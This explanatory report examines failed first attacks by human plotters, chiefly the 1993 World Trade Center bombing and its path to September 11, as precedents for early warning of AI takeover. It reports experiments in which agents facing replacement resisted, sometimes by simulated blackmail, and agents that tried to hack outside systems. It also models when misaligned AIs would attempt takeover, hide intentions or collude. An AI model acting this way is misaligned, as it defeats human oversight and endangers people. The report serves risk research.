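# Failed first attempts by human attackers and plotters as precedents for AI early warning

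## What is a failed first attempt, and what must happen for it to serve as a warning?

In 2000 al-Qaeda members in Yemen tried and failed to attack an American warship, USS The Sullivans. Later that year they bombed the USS Cole, killing 17 sailors. In 2006 British police broke up a plot to blow up airliners, authorities tightened the rules on carrying liquids aboard, and the plotters never brought down an aircraft. Dahl (2011) mentions both cases in *The Plots that Failed*, a study of 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets, and says that most research on terrorism has dealt with successful attacks.

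People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence have recently also become interested in failures of this kind. Some of them expect AI systems to cause small disasters before large ones, and hope that the small ones will persuade governments to act. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a forum post, rejects this hope. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, treats the matter as open and includes the question of what history can teach about which warnings lead to effective change. Much of that history concerns human attackers and plotters.

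### Failed, botched and foiled attempts

A failed attempt is an attack or seizure of power that somebody began but that did not achieve its main aim, regardless of how much harm it did. An attempt begins when the plotters go beyond talk and start gathering weapons, recruits or access.

If we judge by the attackers' aim, the February 1993 World Trade Center bombing failed even though it killed six people, because the bombers meant to topple one tower into the other and kill thousands. Dahl acknowledges this reading but uses a simpler rule, under which a plot is unsuccessful if nobody carried it out, or if it killed none of its intended victims and caused no significant destruction. By that rule the 1993 bombing succeeded. Dahl's rule suits a database because coders don't have to guess at motives. The aim matters more for studying warnings, because the gap between what the attackers achieved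 and what they intended indicates how much more harm a later attack could do. Even the simpler rule leaves disputes. On Christmas Day 2009 a man's bomb went off aboard an airliner without killing anyone. The US National Counterterrorism Center codes this as an attack, while Dahl codes it as a failed attack.

A botched attempt is one that fails because of the attacker's own errors or bad luck. A foiled attempt is one that the defender stops. The defender is whoever could prevent the next attempt, such as police, a government, the owner of a building or an AI developer. Both kinds of attempt show what the attacker wants. A foiled attempt also shows that the defence worked once, while a botched one may show that there was little or no defence.

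Real cases mix the two. In 1995 plotters in Manila, who meant to blow up a dozen airliners over the Pacific, started a fire in their own apartment that drew the Philippine authorities. The authorities foiled the plot, but they discovered it because of the plotters' clumsiness. In December 1999 a customs agent in Washington State grew suspicious of Ahmed Ressam, the would-be "Millennium bomber", as he tried to enter the country. Dahl classifies his arrest as a chance encounter. A fair test is whether the attack would have succeeded without the lucky accident. If so, the defender should take little comfort from having stopped it.

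In the modern American record, defenders usually stop the plot. Of Dahl's 176 plots, outside forces such as the police stopped 128, and only 15 reached an actual attempt and failed in the execution. The plotters called off nine, and the cause is unknown or disputed for the other 24. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Interventions wholly or partly foiled 82% of them. Only 16 involved a failure of the plotters' own making, a category that START calls "failed" and that includes changes of mind. An intervention also played a part in seven of those 16.

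In most of the foiled plots in START's data, government surveillance or informants were involved from an early stage. Twelve plots reached the final stage even though the authorities had known of them from the first expression of intent. In most of these, undercover officers supplied inert weapons and waited, and some of the plotters might never have got so far alone. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the police stop four out of five serious attacks. The famous cases are no better as a sample, since failed and foiled plots are harder to study than completed attacks and generally affect opinion and policy less, according to Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016).

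Two related terms differ from these. A near miss is an event that could have been a disaster but was not, because of luck or resilience. It does not require an attacker, as when two aircraft pass too close to each other. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger and could move people to act against it. The phrase comes from soldiers and police. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control over AI explains that, for them, it suggests telling people to steer clear, often as a last effort before escalation. Someone who fires a literal warning shot wants people to notice it, whereas an attacker who fails usually does not and may try hard to hide the attempt.

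Writers on AI safety use the term "warning shot" differently. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, defines warning shots as failed attacks that tip humans off to the existence of dangerous AI, and objects to writers who reserve the term for a full global catastrophe. The wider definition above also includes accidents and alarming test results. Under either definition, a warning shot can go unheeded. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page in the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that warning shots are unlikely to be clear and will help far more if people start preparing beforehand.

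### Misaligned AI systems and AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent can delete files itself, whereas someone has to follow a chatbot's bad advice for it to do harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act and directly affect their environment and the systems they connect to.

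A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without malice and without anyone programming the aim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways it can happen. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, systems trained on people's ratings of their answers learned to persuade the raters more often, although the answers were right no more often than before. The system may also generalise wrongly from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot and ignored the coin.

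*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of "misaligned." People who fear an AI takeover use the word in a narrower sense, to describe a system that optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* starts from an AI that attempts a takeover only when it estimates, fairly accurately, that it has a realistic chance. Such a system would hold back while its chances were poor, so there might be no clumsy first attempt to learn from. But an unreliable agent may not behave this way. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) distinguishes propensity, the tendency to attempt an act, from capability, the ability to perform it, and a system can take steps to prevent its own shutdown without being able to prevent it. Waiting may also be risky for the AI, because further training could change its goal or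 the developer could abandon it for a better model, as *Can the AI afford to wait?* points out. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* adds that a small chance may look worth taking when the stakes are high enough. A novel situation could also set off the behaviour without any plan, as *AI might surprise itself by going rogue* suggests.

People dispute how far these arguments about what AI systems might do apply. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* expects any system with a real chance of takeover to behave quite rationally. Tests provide some evidence. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises simulations in which an agent could discover that the company using it was about to replace it or change strategy. In many cases the agent acted against the company, sometimes by simulated blackmail. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described behaviour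 that could undermine human control as occurring mainly in the laboratory, where models "typically fail in basic ways or are detected". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. Failed attempts by AI systems are therefore no longer hypothetical, and the practical problem is how defenders interpret them.

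### The five steps

A failed attempt makes the next one less likely to succeed only if five things happen. The list is original to this report.

1. The defender notices the failure.
2. The defender traces it to its author.
3. The defender reads it as part of a continuing threat.
4. The defender answers with a measure that fits the next attempt.
5. The answer comes in time.

A failed attack can leave its target open to a second one in several ways. Suppose a gang tries to burn down a harbour warehouse, but the fuse goes out and only scorches a door. The night watchman might take the mark for old damage and paint over it, so nobody learns of the attempt. If he reports it, the owner might wrongly blame a clerk he sacked last month, and the police would question the clerk while the gang prepared another attempt. The police might catch the man who lit the fuse but put it down to a private grudge,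 leaving his four friends free to try again. Even if the owner knows about the whole gang, he might only fit a steel door, and they could climb in through the skylight. Students of terrorism call this substitution, meaning that an attacker turns to another method or target after a defence closes the first one. Or the owner might order sprinklers, which would put out a fire wherever it started, but if delivery is due in June, the gang could still attack in May.

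The warehouse burns in all five versions, and in the last one the owner had understood the danger perfectly well.

The defender has to complete every step, so the overall chance of success can be low even when each step is likely to succeed. A defender with an 80% chance of completing each step, given success at the earlier ones, completes all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 90% a step, the figure is 59%. These percentages, like the warehouse, are hypothetical. A defender who misses a step may still come to no harm, because attackers quarrel, lose interest or go to prison over something else, but then the warehouse survives through luck and not because the scorched door served as a warning.

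*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a longer list of criteria for AI. To prompt effective action, an event must be likely to occur, timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, it must turn them against further AI development, and a policy response must be ready. Timing, attribution and an available response have close counterparts in the five steps. Most of the other criteria concern public feeling, because the post is about persuading a whole society to restrain AI development, whereas the police can arrest a bomber without public shock. The two lists differ most over attribution, because the post requires only that people perceive AI as the cause, whether or not it was. That perception might well move a legislature, but it would not help a defender who has to stop a particular attacker, such as the warehouse owner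 who was sure that his clerk was to blame.

The post's cases suggest that even the first step is harder than it looks. In 2015 a cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but it made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline did no physical damage and never touched the pipeline's control systems, yet it led to panic buying of fuel in the United States and direct White House involvement. It drew attention more because it disrupted daily life than because it was technically serious, and a botched attempt often disrupts very little. Even enormous harm doesn't guarantee a response. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths by the post's count, and governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

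*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that, other things being equal, early warning shots are better because they are easier to control and leave more time to respond. But early failures by weak systems are also the easiest to overlook or dismiss. The paper also doubts that attention will produce solutions if the problem is hard. It expects fewer warning shots as systems grow more capable, whether or not anyone has made them safer. If so, a period without incidents after a series of clumsy failures is weak evidence that the threat has passed.

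### What counts as trying again

Attackers can "try again" in three senses: the same people make another attempt, other members of the same movement do, or somebody attacks the same target. Ramzi Yousef, who planned the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, later took part in the Manila airliner plot, so he was a repeat attacker with a new target. The men who flew planes into the World Trade Center in 2001 were not the men who had bombed it in 1993, but they made a second attempt on the same target.

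The answer to almost any question about second attempts depends on whether they are counted by person, movement or target. Counting by movement gives a higher number than counting by person, because a movement outlives the members who die or go to prison. Counting by target can group together attackers who had never heard of each other. The way attempts are counted also changes what the defender should do. Prison stops the people who made the first attempt but may do little to stop a movement that has enough other recruits. Guards and barriers protect one building but leave the attackers free to pick another.

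The closest AI equivalent of a movement may be a line of models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns of a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned agents doing AI research influence their successors' training, so that each generation is also misaligned and more capable than the last. In such a cycle, a developer who withdrew only the model that made the failed attempt would leave other misaligned models in place, much as arresting one plotter leaves the others free.

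## Why would the first attempt come from an attacker who is not ready?

If many plotters prepare the same attack separately, and each strikes when he thinks he is ready, the first to strike is probably the one who most underestimates the job. titotal calls this the "Leeroy Jenkins principle", after a player in an old video of the online game World of Warcraft. While his team is still planning an attack on some monsters, Leeroy rushes in and gets everyone killed. (The players staged the video, but it mocks a real habit.)

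The argument is about AI systems, but titotal also applies it, a little less confidently, to people who misuse AI. Suppose two groups of megalomaniacs each plan to seize a small country with AI-controlled drones. The careful group knows it needs ten years of training and testing, while the gullible group believes the hype and thinks one year is enough. Both run secret tests with ambiguous results. The careful group decides to keep working, but the gullible group takes its results as success and attacks. The attack fails badly and alerts the government, which builds defences that also stop the careful group.

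### A thousand plotters

To show how strong the effect could be, titotal imagines 1,000 AI systems secretly preparing to take over the world. Each system estimates how many years of preparation would give it a good chance of winning, say 80%, and attacks when that time is up. The right answer is ten years. The estimates follow a bell curve centred on ten, with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds of the systems guess between eight and twelve. Most are roughly right, but the date of the first attack depends only on the lowest guess. Over many runs, the first attack came most often at about 3.8 years, and never near ten.

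A single plotter has only about a 1 in 740 chance of guessing below four years. But a thousand plotters have a thousand chances to make that mistake, and the probability that at least one of them does is 74%. With ten plotters it is just over 1%. More generally, if F(t) is the probability that one plotter's guess is t years or less, and the n plotters guess independently, then

P(no attack by year t) = [1 − F(t)]ⁿ

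When n is large, this can be close to zero even if each plotter will almost certainly still be waiting at year t. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average date of the first attack is

E(first attack) = μ − σ · mₙ

Here mₙ is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the mean and the lowest of n guesses. It is 0.85 for three plotters, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for 1,000. With 1,000 plotters, the first attack therefore comes at 10 − 2 × 3.24 ≈ 3.5 years on average. This is slightly below titotal's figure of 3.8 years because 3.8 is the most common result, and a few very early attacks pull the average down.

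The number of plotters matters most when it is small. With ten, titotal's simulation put the most likely first attack at about 7.5 years (the formula gives 7.2, and an average of 6.9), so the first attack still almost always came too early. With three, the first attacker had a decent chance of being properly prepared, one in eight by the formula. titotal therefore expects the effect to be weaker for human megalomaniacs, as there may be only one or two of them at a time. More people would like to rob Fort Knox or take over a large company, and these are easier than conquering the world, so titotal expects AI-assisted attempts at them to come much earlier.

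The number of plotters also determines whether defenders get one warning or many. If every plotter keeps to its schedule, 1,000 plotters produce about six attacks by year five, 23 by year six and 159 by year eight, while ten plotters produce fewer than two by year eight. titotal accepts that a single feeble attack could make people complacent, but doubts that a series of increasingly strong ones would. However, the first attack could panic the remaining plotters into abandoning their schedules and striking before a crackdown.

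titotal describes all of this as speculation about technology that doesn't exist yet, and asks readers not to treat the simulations as serious predictions. They also leave out something important, which is whether the first attack fails. They produce a date, and titotal then assumes that bad forecasters will also be bad at conquest. That is plausible for an attacker who moves at year three or four. It is much less safe for the ten-plotter case. If seven years of preparation happened to give a 60% chance of victory, the typical first attack would be premature and would still probably succeed.

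### What if the plotters make the same mistake?

The simulation treats the 1,000 guesses as independent. That may be reasonable for the thousands of very different AIs titotal has in mind, trained under very different conditions. It is a poor assumption for 1,000 copies of one AI model, which have the same training and probably the same blind spots. If one copy overrates its chances, the others probably will too.

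The following calculation is this report's own, not titotal's. Split each plotter's error into a part that all the plotters share and a part that is its own. Let ρ be the correlation between any two plotters' guesses, which here is also the share of the variance that comes from the common part. The common part moves every plotter's date by the same amount and is zero on average, so only the individual part separates the first attacker from the rest:

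E(first attack) = μ − σ · √(1 − ρ) · mₙ

With ρ = 0.9 and 1,000 plotters, this gives 10 − 2 × 0.316 × 3.24 ≈ 8 years, compared with 3.5 when the errors are independent. Four independent plotters would also average about 8 years, so by this measure 1,000 near-identical copies provide about as much early warning as those four.

| Correlation between guesses | Average first attack (year) | Average gap between the first attack and the typical plotter's date (years) | Chance that the first attacker has prepared for ten years or more |
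|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 6.5 | practically nil |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 37% |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 50% |

The third column may matter more than the second. When the guesses are independent, a defender has more than six years between the first attack and the date when the typical plotter is ready. At a correlation of 0.9 the gap is about two years, so a defence that takes three years to build comes too late to stop most of the plotters. The outcome also depends more on luck. If the shared error happens to be optimistic, nearly all the copies attack too early and most of them may fail, but if it is pessimistic, even the hastiest copy may be ready.

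The value of 0.9 is only an illustration. Copies of one AI model do different jobs and see different information, which would make their estimates differ. titotal also counts successive versions, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as different AIs, and they probably share fewer errors than copies do. The correction also applies to people, because members of one movement who learn from the same leader and the same manual tend to make the same errors.

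Competent AIs might also cooperate to restrain or destroy reckless ones that could alert humans. titotal can't rule this out, but thinks that humans might detect such a group and that its members would have good reason to betray it. Even the rational members couldn't be sure that the others were rational. This reply is stronger for a group of different AIs than for copies of one model, which might find it easier to predict each other. But humans are also built much alike, and they still fail to coordinate.

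A plotter could also correct for the problem on its own. Auctions have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates what an oil field is worth tends to win it and then lose money, so experienced bidders bid less than their own estimate. A plotter who knew that the first attacker is usually the most overconfident one could wait longer than seemed necessary. But for the first of 1,000 independent plotters to attack at year ten on average, every one of them would have to add about six and a half years to its own estimate, since any plotter that didn't would attack first.

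### What if AI systems improve while the plotters wait?

In the basic simulation, all the plotters start on the same day. But developers release AI systems one after another, and later ones should be better at both planning and judging their chances. To model this, titotal spread the releases over five years. Over that period, the preparation a system needs falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of the estimates falls from three years to one. Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker moved 7.6 years too soon. The weaker systems could attack first because they were released earlier, and the better ones arrived too late to use their better judgement.

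titotal also found a version in which the attacker wins. Here the releases stretch over 50 years, the time needed falls from 100 years to one, and the standard deviation falls from ten years to a tenth of a year. The early systems are still overconfident, but they think a takeover will take so long that the later systems overtake them. When titotal cut the initial requirement from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again.

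Rough arithmetic shows why such a modest change reverses the result. The last system appears in year 50 and knows it needs one year, so it strikes in year 51. If a system from the first year really needs 100 years, it has to underestimate that by 49 years to strike before year 51. That is an error of nearly five standard deviations, which almost never happens. If it needs only 70 years, an error of 19 years is enough. That is less than two standard deviations, and with many early systems, at least one will make an error that large.

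The attacker wins when the task looks enormous at first, early errors are small relative to it, and capabilities then improve quickly. titotal considers this unlikely and adds that humans would at least have decades to expose the plotters. titotal also concedes that the argument fails if an AI improves itself so fast that it goes from harmless to unstoppable almost at once, although weaker systems might still attack before any AI could start improving that fast.

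### Would a capable attacker wait?

Kokotajlo (2020) raised the main objection before titotal's post, in a LessWrong question titled *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* He gave the example of an AI about as clever as a very clever politician, which escapes and conquers North Korea before anyone stops it. He thought such events were not very plausible. In his view, there is only a narrow range between an AI too weak to do frightening damage and one too strong to fail, and an AI within that range would probably recognise its position and wait.

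One commenter asked whether this was true of humans, and found it plausible if the attacker has to take over a country, but not if killing many people or scaring the public is enough. Kokotajlo replied that almost no human could get close to taking over the world, and that those with a decent chance who were also reckless enough to try were a tiny fraction. But he agreed that the range is not narrow for humans or AI if lesser harms count. Much of the disagreement came from his definition, which required a single event that would change the minds of more than half of the people who dismissed the danger. He accepted that a series of minor events could have the same effect and was much more likely.

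For human attackers, the commenter's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. The 1993 World Trade Center bombers were well inside the range, since they could kill people but not topple a tower, and they attacked without waiting until they could.

The remaining claim is that an AI in the range would know it and hold back. This depends on the order in which its abilities develop. An AI that learns to hide its intentions and judge its chances before it learns to conquer anything will make no clumsy first attempt, even if all three abilities improve gradually. Similarly, sailors planning a mutiny can keep quiet until enough of them have joined, and the captain may hear nothing until they take the ship. In titotal's terms, such an attacker has a very small standard deviation. If the standard deviation were half a year instead of two years, the average first attack among 1,000 independent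 plotters would come at 8.4 years.

*Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum post, argues that because AI abilities are uneven, a system that excels in some areas could still overestimate itself or misunderstand a key constraint. titotal likewise sees no reason why an AI couldn't be superhuman at mathematics and hopeless at geopolitics. One commenter on Kokotajlo's question suggested an even more basic error, in which an AI doesn't understand that it runs on a physical machine and shuts itself down by destroying the wrong data centre, but put the chance of a warning from something in this category at only 2–10%.

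Even an AI that judges its chances correctly might attack early, because waiting is also risky. Kokotajlo's best guess for a warning shot was an AI that gambles on a 1% chance of success, and he gave something like this a probability of about 5%. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes an AI that tries at 10% because it expects more powerful AIs to arrive later, and titotal considers attempts at odds as long as a million to one. Some AIs might wait until they are 99.999% sure, but all of the dangerous ones would have to be that cautious to prevent an early attack.

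The sceptics accept that weaker systems may blunder. The online resources for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies state that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", and conclude that any disaster that could serve as a warning would almost certainly come from a much dumber AI. titotal would agree that the first attack will come from a weaker AI. The two sides disagree about whether stopping a weak AI helps against a strong one.

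The commenter who asked about humans expected plenty of visible misbehaviour from AI systems, such as embezzlement and threats against users, and thought it fairly unlikely, at perhaps 10–20%, that every AI would want only to take over. But the commenter also expected developers to gradually eliminate the visible failures, leaving misbehaviour that was patient and treacherous. Whether the earlier incidents had worked as a warning would then depend on how far people were willing to generalise from them.

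## Why did the 1993 World Trade Center bombing not prevent the September 11 attacks?

On 26 February 1993, a truck bomb exploded in the underground garage of the World Trade Center in New York. The blast opened a hole seven storeys high, killed six people and injured more than a thousand. Ramzi Yousef, who planted the bomb, later said he had hoped to kill 250,000. An FBI agent at the scene called the low number of deaths a miracle. In September 2001, other attackers destroyed the twin towers by flying airliners into them.

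The defenders had eight and a half years between the two attacks, and they started quickly. *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, highly praises the investigation. Within days the FBI had traced a piece of the bombers' vehicle to a rental van that Mohammed Salameh had reported stolen the day before the bombing. Salameh kept calling the rental office to get back his $400 deposit, and agents arrested him there on 4 March. They soon had several other plotters in custody, but Yousef had fled to Pakistan immediately after the bombing and stayed free for nearly two years.

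The bombing also helped the FBI stop the next plot. The arrests led agents to a mosque in Brooklyn and to Omar Abdel Rahman, a blind Egyptian cleric who preached there that Muslims had a duty to fight the United States. The FBI had once had an informant with access to this circle but had in effect dropped him shortly before the bombing, according to *Joint Inquiry Staff Statement* (Hill, 2002), a review of earlier attacks for the congressional inquiry into September 11. Agents took him back after the bombing and, with his help, learned of a plan to bomb several New York landmarks, including the Holland and Lincoln tunnels. In June 1993 they arrested Abdel Rahman and his associates. The first attack therefore worked as a warning, at least for a few months and against people close to the original bombers.

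### A solved case

Courts convicted Salameh, Abdel Rahman, Yousef and several others. The 9/11 Commission argues that this success had the bad side effect of making the legal system look well equipped to deal with terrorism.

A criminal trial has to decide whether the defendants are guilty, so the New York prosecutors couldn't present all their evidence about people they had not charged. Investigators kept pursuing those people and hoped to try them later. The prosecutors did show that there were other plotters. Materials taken from Ahmad Ajaj, who had travelled to New York with Yousef in 1992, indicated that the plotting had begun at or near Khaldan, a training camp on the Afghanistan-Pakistan border. But the trials did not bring Osama bin Laden's network to the attention of the public or policymakers.

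The case also ended with the verdict, and nobody in the courtroom had the job of asking whether worse attacks might follow, or of comparing several cases to learn how such men entered the country, raised money and operated once they were there. Ajaj and Yousef, for example, had both arrived at Kennedy Airport with false papers. Immigration officers arrested Ajaj but let Yousef in because he claimed asylum. A prosecutor would treat this as evidence against the two men, but it also showed a weakness at the border that mattered for preventing the next attack.

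The government's lawyers stressed how serious the crime was and how technically ingenious Yousef had been, but the public remembered "stupid Salameh" and his $400 deposit on the rented van. This impression influenced the police too. Raymond Kelly, New York's police commissioner at the time, recalled in CBS News' *1st Trade Center Attack* (2003) that Salameh's arrest had been "a sigh of relief", because it suggested that they were dealing with "an ad hoc group of amateurs". He said the authorities had not seen an international conspiracy.

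Kelly's first impression was partly right. The plotters had spent only about four months on the attack and drew on a bank account of less than $10,000. Hill also describes Yousef's collaborators as far less skilled than he was. But the police had caught the collaborators, while Yousef, the most capable member of the group, had left the country on the day of the bombing. The prisoners were therefore a poor guide to what the group could do. The same bias is likely after any botched attack, because clumsy attackers are easier to catch.

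The New York authorities may also have closed an earlier case too soon. In 1990 El Sayyid Nosair assassinated Meir Kahane, a militant rabbi. FBI officials, who had some interest in blaming other agencies, told Hill's staff that the city police and the district attorney's office had resisted calling the murder a conspiracy because they wanted to resolve a volatile situation quickly. Searchers took 47 boxes of notes and paramilitary manuals from Nosair's home, but nobody translated much of this material for at least two years, which does not reflect well on any of the agencies. One of the men who had helped Nosair later took part in the 1993 bombing. The FBI's New York office first heard of bin Laden through this case, because he had given money for Nosair's defence.

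It is harder to say how much of the later complacency came from the trials. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, another chapter of the same report, contains evidence for a different explanation, which is that few Americans had died. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 before September 11. The commissioners found no polling organisation that had asked about terrorism in a major national survey in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001. By then al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in Africa and the USS Cole, and several of the organisers were still free. If tidy verdicts had been the main reason for the public's lack of interest, these unfinished cases should have attracted more attention. James Kallstrom, a former assistant director of the FBI, told CBS News that it was much easier to reach a consensus with 3,000 people dead.

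### Why did the FBI not shift its effort to prevention?

Louis Freeh, who became director of the FBI in 1993, drew the right lesson. In his first budget request after the bombing, he told Congress that "merely solving this type of crime is not enough" and that the FBI had to stop terrorists before they acted. He posted more FBI staff abroad, especially in the Middle East, created a counterterrorism division at headquarters and arranged for the FBI and CIA to exchange senior officials.

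But Freeh also believed the FBI's 56 field offices should do most of its work, and he gave them more power without imposing his priorities on them. The offices mostly focused on drugs, gangs and white-collar crime. The FBI measured performance by arrests, indictments and convictions, so a long intelligence investigation that might never reach a courtroom did little for an agent's career. The 9/11 Commission found that, with a few exceptions, the field offices did not put significant resources into terrorism and often spent money meant for it on other things.

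The FBI's counterterrorism budget tripled in the mid-1990s, after the bombing. It then stayed roughly level from 1998 to 2001, even though a new strategic plan in 1998 had made national security, including counterterrorism, the top priority. In 2000 the FBI still had twice as many agents working on drugs as on terrorism. New agents spent three days of a 16-week course on counterterrorism and counterintelligence combined. By September 2001 the FBI had never completed an assessment of the overall terrorist threat to the American homeland. Some officials blamed the FBI's leaders for this, while others blamed Congress and the White House budget office.

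The analysts also needed time to work out who they were facing. They were used to terrorists backed by a government, but these bombers came from several countries, some of which were hostile to one another. Hill reports that one investigator first suspected Serbs, prevailing opinion later favoured Libya, and others thought Iraq wanted revenge for the Gulf War. The Iraqi theory gained support when investigators learned that Yousef had travelled on a valid Iraqi passport.

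In July 1995, a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint assessment for policymakers, predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and a growing danger over the next several years. It listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the likely targets. It also warned that the 1993 bombers had wanted to kill many people rather than achieve a more traditional political goal. The government thus understood the first attack accurately more than six years before the second. Yet neither the FBI nor the CIA assigned anyone to work exclusively on extremists like the bombers until January 1996. The 1997 update to the estimate devoted three sentences to bin Laden, and the agencies produced no other national estimate on terrorism before September 11.

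Kallstrom also complained that the barrier between counterterrorism agents and criminal investigators got higher every year. The barrier arose because courts approved foreign-intelligence wiretaps only if intelligence was their primary purpose, and Justice Department officials feared losing cases if prosecutors appeared to be directing the surveillance. In July 1995, the same month as the estimate, the attorney general issued formal rules on what the FBI could share with prosecutors. Each agency had a defensible reason for its behaviour, but together they left the people who best understood the threat with little influence over the people who could act on it.

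### What did the attackers learn?

The attackers, as well as the defenders, could study the 1993 bombing. The 9/11 Commission's chapter *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland* calls Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, Yousef's uncle, the principal architect of September 11. He had played a very small part in the 1993 bombing, talking to Yousef by telephone during the preparations and wiring $660 to Salameh's bank account.

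According to Mohammed, Yousef's sudden fame inspired him to start planning attacks on the United States. In 1994 the two men went to the Philippines and began preparing the Manila plot, a plan to blow up 12 airliners within two days. Yousef carried out trial bombings of a cinema and a Philippine Airlines flight. The plot collapsed in January 1995, after the apartment fire in Manila, and Pakistani authorities arrested Yousef in Islamabad the following month. By then Mohammed was back at his government job in Qatar. American prosecutors obtained an indictment against him in January 1996, but a Qatari official probably warned him, and he fled to Afghanistan.

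Khalid Sheikh Mohammed arranged a meeting with bin Laden in Afghanistan in mid-1996. He described the 1993 bombing and the Manila plot, and proposed training pilots to crash airliners into buildings in the United States. Bin Laden said little at the meeting, but he approved the idea in late 1998 or early 1999. In the spring of 1999, he, Mohammed and al-Qaeda's operations chief drew up a first list of targets. Mohammed was the one who wanted to hit the World Trade Center.

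Mohammed later claimed that the 1993 attack had taught him that bombs could be "problematic" and that he needed a more novel method. By his account, he changed methods because bombing had disappointed him, whereas in a textbook case of substitution the attacker changes because someone has blocked the old method. But almost everything known about his reasoning comes from his interrogation after his capture in 2003. The 9/11 commissioners saw only intelligence reports based on the interrogations. They could submit questions but had no control over whether or how interrogators asked them, and they could not speak to the interrogators to judge the prisoners' credibility. They checked the statements against documents and other witnesses where they could.

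Mohammed claimed that the 1993 attack had put him off bombs, but he probably moved away from them more slowly than he said. His next two plans were to bomb airliners and American cargo planes. In 1999 he still wanted half of what became the September 11 operation to involve blowing up airliners over East Asia. That half was a refinement of his earlier Manila plot, and bin Laden cancelled it in 2000. Mohammed also insisted that he had always meant to crash hijacked planes into buildings. He described an original plan for ten planes, in which he would land the tenth himself and give a speech. The 9/11 Commission treats this plan as theatre, with Mohammed as the star.

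There is better evidence that the plotters were moving towards using aircraft as weapons. In early 1995 Abdul Hakim Murad, an accomplice in the Manila plot, told the Philippine authorities that he and Yousef had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. He said this eight years before Mohammed's capture, so Mohammed can't have invented the story after he was caught. The authorities therefore heard about the idea only two years after the first bombing.

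The bombing may have helped Mohammed more by getting him a meeting with bin Laden than by teaching him about methods. The two men were not yet close, and Mohammed admitted that bin Laden probably agreed to meet him because of Yousef's fame. Although the bombing fell far short of its aim, it had made Yousef famous, and that fame gave his uncle Mohammed access to an organisation with the money and trained volunteers that the 1993 group had lacked.

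Meanwhile, the defenders prepared for the kind of plot they had already seen. In 1996, after the crash of TWA Flight 800, President Clinton set up a commission on aviation security under Vice President Gore. It focused on bombs aboard aircraft, the method of the Manila plot, and did not mention suicide hijackings. It did draw attention to lax screening of passengers and their belongings, and better screening might also have helped against hijackers.

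### Was September 11 really a second attempt?

The objection that different groups were behind the two attacks, and that hindsight joins them into one story, has considerable merit. Yousef's group was a loose collection of people who came together for one plot. Mohammed refused bin Laden's invitation to join al-Qaeda in 1996 and, by his own account, joined only in late 1998 or 1999. The 1995 estimate had described the greatest danger as "transient groupings of individuals" without a strong organisation, which the 9/11 Commission calls an excellent summary of what was then known. Analysts who did not see al-Qaeda behind the 1993 bombers were describing the bombers fairly accurately.

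The 9/11 Commission Report itself raises the problem of hindsight, quoting the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings, probably hundreds of thousands. Even a 1998 report that some Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center could not be corroborated.

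But September 11 was also, in a looser sense, a second attempt by the same movement, though not by the same organisation. Mohammed helped to pay for the 1993 bombing and designed the September 11 attacks. Bin Laden had helped to pay for the legal defence of a man from the same New York circle as the bombers, and later wanted to free Abdel Rahman from prison.

The objection therefore holds only in part. Nobody in 1993 could reasonably have predicted al-Qaeda's hijackings from a van bomb in a garage, but the defenders could have expected another attempt at mass killing, and in 1995 some of them did. Other officials still failed to take the bombing into account. In August 1999, intelligence staff at the Federal Aviation Administration considered a "suicide hijacking operation" by bin Laden's followers. They judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not negotiate for the release of Abdel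 Rahman and other prisoners. Even without hindsight, it was a mistake to assume that the hijackers would want to bargain, because the national estimate had warned four years earlier that the 1993 bombers simply wanted to kill people.

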